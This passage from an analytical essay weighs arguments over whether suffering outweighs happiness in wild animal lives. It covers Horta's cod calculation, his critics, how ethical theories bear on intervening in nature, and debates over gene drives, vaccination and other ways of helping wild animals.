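This last suggestion is the most speculative, but it could settle the question for adults because it would make every uneventful hour slightly good. Fear of danger would keep an animal alive just as well, and Ng's assumption that feelings use up an animal's resources implies that uneventful hours are neutral. Browning and Veit won't count a cautious animal's fear without evidence that it feels afraid, so by the same standard they would need evidence that an exploring animal feels pleasure.

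Veit has since weakened one part of the 2023 paper's case, the expectation that welfare and fitness go together most of the time. In *The Role of Emotional Suffering in the Animal Kingdom*, Veit (2025) finds that negative emotions such as fear and anger help animals survive and breed, but sees no reason to expect them to lead to more happiness later. An anxious animal may live longer because it is careful, without enjoying its life any more. He adds that he and Browning never argued that wild animals' lives are wonderful, only that the debate needs much more data. The two have returned to the subject in a chapter for a book on wildlife welfare, *Does the welfare of wildlife matter?* (2026, in press).

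### How much pleasure a short life holds

Horta's argument is mainly about animals that die young. Browning and Veit's most useful point is that these animals may eat, rest and explore before they die. Ng's model leaves this out because it assigns each animal that fails to reproduce only a single quantity of suffering. Horta writes that such animals have "little (or no) happiness", but he offers no evidence about what they do in the hours or days before they die.

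Browning and Veit add that very young animals may have only faint feelings. If chance decides which of them die, the ability to suffer would help them little, and a brain complex enough for suffering takes a lot of resources to grow. They rework Horta's cod example, assuming that the young suffer 1,000 times as intensely as the two surviving adults enjoy themselves. Pleasure still outweighs suffering, by "over 8x" according to the paper, though its own figures work out to about five times. But they compare the two adults' 16-year lives with only one spawning of two million eggs. If the female spawned more than five times, suffering would outweigh pleasure.

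The blogger Bentham's Bulldog defended Horta's kind of argument in August 2025. He asks readers whether a life would be worth living if it consisted of a week of hunger and danger and ended in starvation or being killed by a predator. Ten minutes of dying is only about a thousandth of a week, but he would not accept ten minutes of being boiled alive in exchange for an extra week of life. He thinks the pain of dying is probably hundreds or thousands of times as intense as the pleasure of ordinary existence.

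For fish, he also assumes that each adult that breeds is matched by 10,000 early larvae that take ten minutes to die and have a 10% chance of being conscious, and 1,000 later larvae that take a day to die and have a 50% chance. The adult lives for a year and has a 75% chance. Weighted by these probabilities, the larvae spend about 507 days dying and the adult spends 274 days alive, so suffering would prevail even if the two were equally intense. Nearly all of the 507 days come from the later larvae, which he gives a day to die because he guesses that most of them starve. If they also died in ten minutes, the total would be about ten days, and dying would have to be about 26 times as intense as living for suffering to prevail.

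The thought experiment shows how much a human being would give to avoid a painful death, but critics dispute whether a larva's suffering is anything like that intense, and better figures would not settle the question. Bentham's Bulldog answers that behaviour is better evidence than evolutionary models, and that fish close to death act as if they were in severe pain. This is reasonable for adult fish, but most of the deaths he counts are of larvae.

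He has a sharper reply to the idea that selection makes animals that will soon die feel less pain. It should then make them feel less pleasure too, so a life of weak feelings that ends in starvation may still be bad on balance. This reply defends Horta's claim about individual lives but weakens his claim about nature as a whole. If the young feel everything weakly while adults feel fully, the adults' experiences count for more in the total, and Horta thinks those are plausibly good. Commenters, crediting Carl Shulman, added that where hardly any animals breed, a single meal or mating may be worth a high risk of injury, so selection may have made rewards intense and punishments weak. Like Ng's model, this is a conjecture about what selection would favour, and nobody has tested it on animals' feelings.

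### Agnosticism or a positive balance

The critics make a good case for being agnostic about whether suffering outweighs happiness overall, but they do not show that happiness prevails. Browning and Veit say much the same of their own paper. They are more optimistic than most writers, but they think that without more data both sides are "merely trading intuitions". The balance would be better if shock numbs pain, if these animals are only dimly sentient, or if they enjoy exploring, but nobody knows by how much.

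The wide range of possible intensities shows that the evidence is far from settling the matter. Horta's two sets of cod figures balance when the young's suffering is somewhere between a ninth and about 316 times as intense as the adults' wellbeing. Bentham's Bulldog's estimate runs from hundreds to thousands, while in Groff and Ng's model a single failure's suffering can be a billionth of a success's enjoyment. Evidence that narrowed this range for even one species of fish would be more useful than another general argument about evolution.

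Horta is therefore more confident than the evidence allows when he claims that suffering "vastly outweighs" happiness. His claim about individual lives is more plausible in some cases than in others. A young animal that becomes sentient, never finds food and starves over several days has probably had a bad life, and none of the critics' arguments makes that unlikely. A young fish that feeds for a week before a larger fish swallows it whole may have had a mildly good life.

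For some people, the answer does not depend on these ratios. In his comment on Groff's summary, Tomasik wrote that most disagreement about the balance of suffering and happiness in nature comes from differences in values. He believes that no amount of pleasure in other animals, or at other times, can outweigh extreme, unbearable suffering. Someone who shares that belief needs to know only whether some wild animals suffer unbearably.

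## From the balance of suffering to helping wild animals

Horta thinks people have reason to help wild animals even if happiness prevails in nature. If someone can feed a starving animal without making others worse off, the happiness of animals elsewhere is no reason to leave it hungry. But helping can make others worse off, and ethical theories differ on when that is acceptable. This is why Horta still regards the prevalence of suffering as extremely important.

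### Which theories need suffering to prevail

Classical utilitarians judge an outcome by its total happiness minus its total suffering. Suppose a starving animal has a wellbeing of −10 and a thriving one has +20. A policy that raises the first to −5 and lowers the second to +14 reduces the total from 10 to 9, so a classical utilitarian would reject it.

Other theories support the measure. Negative utilitarians, who aim to reduce suffering and do not let happiness make up for it, would accept it because the thriving animal loses only happiness. Prioritarians think that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. If they count the starving animal's gain double, they weigh 10 against 6 and also accept the measure. Egalitarians, who think inequality is bad in itself, would welcome it because it narrows the gap from 30 to 19. Sufficientarians, who want everyone to reach a minimum level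 of wellbeing, would put the starving animal first as long as the other stayed above the minimum.

Horta is sympathetic to these views. He writes that they require helping those who suffer greatly even at the risk of making thriving animals less happy, which is too strong for some versions. The prioritarian above would refuse to help if the thriving animal lost 11, and an egalitarian may also care about the total. Both have a reason to help whether or not suffering outweighs happiness, but they still need to know how much happiness they would sacrifice.

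Horta thinks that because suffering outweighs happiness in nature, classical utilitarians no longer need to worry that interfering with nature will destroy more happiness than it saves. He thinks they also lose a reason to conserve nature for the sake of the animals in it. If happiness prevailed, they would have that reason even though some animals would suffer as a result of conservation.

The overall balance of happiness and suffering cannot always settle the worry about interference. Suppose a forest's animals have 100 units of happiness and 150 of suffering. A measure that removes 10 units of suffering and 12 of happiness makes things worse, even though there is more suffering than happiness overall. The balance is a good guide to changes that affect all the animals alike, such as clearing the whole forest. To judge a feeding programme, we need to know about the particular animals it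 affects.

Horta's examples of help that is possible now are feeding animals in severe winters and curing their diseases. If most wild lives are bad, these measures could increase suffering, because a bullfrog that survives the winter may lay 10,000 eggs. Wild Animal Initiative's *Core Concepts* (2023) explains that helping a population grow is harmful if its members' lives are net-negative on average. Horta admits that such measures would help few animals and wouldn't address the main problem, but he doesn't consider that they might make it worse.

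### The charge of speciesism

Horta expects critics to object that intervention is dangerous or that we have no right to intervene. He replies that humans constantly alter nature by farming, mining and building, and also to protect species and restore ecosystems. He argues that humans could stop intervening altogether only if everyone committed suicide, so we can only choose how to intervene. Few people object to farming, and he thinks nobody would object to altering an ecosystem if that would save human lives. He concludes that people who object only when animals would benefit are speciesist.

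The charge is fair against someone who would flood a valley to supply a city with water but demands certainty before anyone vaccinates a fox. But some people fear unforeseen harm no matter who benefits, and the charge fails against them. In *Wild Animal Suffering is Intractable*, the philosophers Nicolas Delon and Duncan Purves (2018) cite industrial farming as evidence that humans are bad at predicting what large changes to nature will do, since it fed people but also depleted topsoil and created dead zones at sea. They also cite David Morrow, who argues that causing harm is worse than allowing it and therefore sets a high bar for engineering the climate, even though such a project is meant largely to protect people.

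Someone can also accept farming and doubt Horta's proposal without favouring humans, because farming reliably produces food, whereas nobody has shown that they can reduce the total suffering in an ecosystem. Delon and Purves add that interfering with nature without understanding the effects does not justify interfering more.

They accept that their argument also threatens some conservation projects, such as moving pikas (small mountain mammals) north to escape global warming. But they would allow some projects for the sake of other values, such as the health of an ecosystem. Horta argues that people who put ecosystems before individuals should, to be consistent, favour killing humans to protect nature. The writer Pentti Linkola did, but hardly any others do. This argument works against people who value only ecosystems, but not against those who give weight to both ecosystems and individuals,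 including humans. In 2015 Horta replied to this mixed view that the suffering of trillions of animals must at some point outweigh the value of ecosystems. That may be true, but it doesn't help find an intervention that would reduce the suffering.

### Whether anyone can predict the results

Delon and Purves accept that wild animal suffering gives us a reason to prevent it, and they set aside the question of whether it outweighs happiness. They object only to large-scale interventions. Everyone in the debate, including Horta, agrees that an intervention is justified only if we can be confident enough that it won't make things worse. Delon and Purves argue that no large-scale proposal meets this condition.

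One proposal they criticize is the philosopher Kyle Johannsen's plan to use gene drives to make animals with huge broods less fertile. Gene drives are genetic changes that spread through a population because far more offspring than usual inherit them. Johannsen illustrates the problem of early death with a study of wall lizards in which only 48 of 194 young reached maturity.

If animals laid fewer eggs, fewer young might die, but the population could collapse. If each female bullfrog laid 100 eggs instead of 10,000 and two young still survived, early deaths per female would fall from 9,998 to 98. For two to survive, though, the survival rate would have to rise from 0.02% to 2%. If the rate stayed the same, each generation would be a hundredth the size of the one before. More of the young would probably survive in a less crowded pond, but nobody knows how many more.

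Delon and Purves fear that the species would die out, because large broods help a population survive disease and changes in its habitat. Its predators might then starve. Johannsen suggests engineering plants for the predators to eat, but Delon and Purves reply that cats hunt even when well fed, and that predators might compete with their former prey for plants. They raise similar doubts about David Pearce's idea of genetically altering predators so that they stop hunting.

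These objections are based on a general view of ecosystems. An ecosystem can settle into several states, and its resilience is the amount of disturbance it can absorb without shifting to another. It is more resilient if several species do the same job, because the others can make up for the loss of one. Altering a species' breeding or diet can remove that protection, making a sudden shift more likely and its results harder to predict. Climate change adds to the uncertainty. Delon and Purves conclude that large interventions are as likely to increase suffering as to reduce it.

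If the chances really are equal, and the possible gains and losses are the same size, the expected effect on suffering is zero, which gives no reason for or against intervening. Delon and Purves therefore add other considerations, including the distinction between causing and allowing harm and the value that many people see in wild nature. They also quote Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson, who think it is much easier to damage a well-ordered ecosystem than to improve it.

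This last point assumes that an order that keeps an ecosystem running is also good for the animals in it. Horta denies that, and natural selection gives no reason to expect it. But animals are adapted to the conditions they live in, so a sudden collapse would probably starve or sicken many of them. Some advocates might welcome even a collapse if it left fewer short-lived young. Delon and Purves answer that nobody can rule out other major effects, and that this hope depends on the animals' lives not being worth living.

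### The replies

Horta and Dayron Teran (2023), in *Reducing Wild Animal Suffering Effectively*, defend more modest help. They recommend rescuing animals from harmful weather, vaccinating them, and reducing suffering among animals that live alongside people. They rely on Animal Ethics' survey of several hundred scholars and students in the natural sciences about ways of helping wild animals. According to Animal Ethics' *A new academic paper responds to objections against helping wild animals* (2023), the results suggest that scientists are likely to support these three kinds of help.

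The survey partly answers Delon and Purves's complaint that too few people would support the necessary research. But scientists' support for a measure is not evidence that it reduces total suffering. Delon and Purves had also exempted small-scale help, such as freeing a deer from a fence, because it is unlikely to disrupt an ecosystem, so Horta and Teran defend many measures that the two never opposed. The disagreement is over Horta and Teran's further suggestion that some uncontroversial measures may reduce suffering across a whole ecosystem.

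The two sides are close on what to do next. Delon and Purves recommend starting with small experiments, measuring the results and adjusting. They want models that predict how a change will affect animals' wellbeing as well as biodiversity. But they suspect the problem may be too difficult for more research to achieve much. Horta sees ignorance as a reason to do more research. Catia Faria's *Tractability* (2023), a chapter of *Animal Ethics in the Wild*, also rejects the claim that wild animal suffering is intractable.

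*Wild Animal Suffering Is Not Intractable* (2026) goes further and argues that research for the distant future is not enough, because animals are suffering now. On this view, people may act on incomplete knowledge when the likely benefit to animals is large and the ecological risk is relatively small. Tristan Katz (2025), in *The Ethical Implications of Wild Animal Suffering for Conservation and Wildlife Management*, similarly argues that the urgency of the suffering undermines the usual reasons for waiting. Katz still favours caution, because an irreversible change could prevent people from finding better ways to help later.

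Reversibility is a useful test for choosing between proposals. People can stop a vaccination campaign if it goes wrong. With a gene drive, they could release a second drive to overwrite the first, but as Delon and Purves note, this might not undo the effects on the ecosystem.

### Horta's priorities and Animal Ethics

In 2010, people could not yet remove the main causes of suffering in nature, so Horta did not recommend any large intervention. He wanted advocates to concentrate on starting a debate about the idyllic view, opposing speciesism, and researching ways to help. He thought that even many vegans were speciesist about wild animals. He also wanted campaigns against speciesism to stay separate from environmentalism, which the public might confuse with concern for animals.

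In 2015 he added that persuading people to help is more important than knowing how, because knowledge is useless if nobody wants to act on it. But people eager to act can do harm if they have misjudged how wild animals' lives go, so the research matters for preventing harm as well as for efficiency.

Animal Ethics, which Horta co-founded, has followed these priorities closely. Horta co-wrote its 2020 guide to wild animal suffering. Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends charities to donors, funded the guide. In it, Animal Ethics presents arguments against speciesism and compares animal ethics with environmental ethics before turning to welfare biology. Its strategy also combines research with efforts to change attitudes. Animal Ethics names vaccination, severe weather and urban animals as promising research topics, much as Horta and Teran do.

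Some people already give the kind of help Horta had in mind. In Tasmania, volunteers treat wombats for mange, and a research team is developing a longer-lasting treatment. Animal Ethics' *Vaccinating and healing sick animals* attributes this work to concern for the wombats themselves, since mange is unlikely to wipe them out and there are no reports of it spreading from them to domesticated animals. Keeping more wombats alive still affects their numbers, but a wombat usually raises one young at a time, so saving one leads to far fewer early deaths among offspring than saving a frog would.

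### Horta's influence, and what others contributed

Advocates who say that most wild animals die young may have learned it from Ng or Tomasik, and the idea of welfare biology comes from Ng. Delon and Purves take their estimates of animal numbers, including 10 trillion fish, from Tomasik. Horta's own contributions are easier to identify: the phrase "idyllic view", the cod calculation, and the emphasis on speciesism as the main obstacle to helping. In a talk to effective altruists, who look for the most cost-effective ways to do good, Horta (2018) began with the idyllic view and then argued for a new field of research.

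Citations are firmer evidence of the paper's influence. *Wild animal ethics*, by the philosopher Jeff Sebo (2021), cites the 2010 paper on early death in the wild. Delon and Purves cite it with works by Tomasik and Richard Dawkins on the scale of suffering, though they leave open whether suffering outweighs happiness. So the paper has helped establish wild animal suffering as a subject even among philosophers who reject or set aside parts of its argument.

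Wild Animal Initiative cites the cod example too, but calls it speculation that cod may have net-negative lives on average. The organisation promotes research and does not take a position on the overall balance. It wants scientists to find out which animals are sentient and from what age, what they experience at each stage of life, and which measures would help under a range of assumptions. It mentions contraception as one possibility, since this might reduce deaths among the young in some populations without changing the total number of animals. This resembles Johannsen's aim, but people could try contraception on one population and then stop.

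Cameron Meyer Shorb, who has led Wild Animal Initiative, notes that people already do things that plausibly help wild animals, such as shrinking the range of the New World screwworm, a fly whose larvae eat living flesh. The hard part is knowing the indirect effects on other species. He adds that distributing malaria bed nets and reducing factory farming also have unknown effects on wild animals. Anyone who demands a full account of the effects on all wild animals before helping some of them should therefore demand the same of projects for people. This is a better consistency argument than Horta's because it doesn't accuse anyone of prejudice.

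### The dispute over net-negative lives

Groff and Ng found that evolutionary theory leaves the balance of suffering and enjoyment uncertain, and they advised people to support conventional conservation in the meantime. One reason to agree is that people can change a preserved habitat later but cannot reverse an extinction. Someone confident that most wild lives are bad will reply that every year of delay adds to the suffering.

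Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Long-Run Human Impact On Wild Animal Suffering*, takes the more confident view and treats humanity's effect on wild animals as important in deciding whether a larger human population would be good. The disagreement bears even more directly on rewilding, or returning land to nature. A commenter on *Rewilding is extremely bad*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, agreed that rewilding would be bad if wild animals' lives were net-negative, but thought the case that they are was only "decent" and that calling it "very powerful" went too far.

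Others put the chance that a small animal's life is net-negative close to even. *Cost-effectiveness accounting for soil nematodes, mites, and springtails* estimates it at 58.7% for nematodes, 55.8% for mites and 55.0% for springtails. If good and bad lives were equally far from neutral, a 55% chance would make the expected value of a springtail's life only a tenth as bad as a life that was certain to be bad. There are so many of these animals that even this small expected loss per animal could outweigh a project's effects on people. But if the estimate fell from 55% to 49%, the expected loss would become an expected gain. The paper therefore calls for more research into whether these lives are good or bad.

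The dispute sharpened in March 2026, when Rethink Priorities published a database of possible interventions. One entry considered biofuel subsidies as a way to reduce the number of invertebrates. It concluded that effective altruists were not well placed to pursue the idea, but some advocates were alarmed that anyone had considered it. They argued that insects clearly prefer to stay alive, and that nobody should kill animals based on an unproven theory about their happiness. The first argument is weak, because natural selection would make an insect avoid death whether its life was good or bad. The second is much stronger, particularly since another participant doubted that the subsidies would reduce invertebrate numbers.
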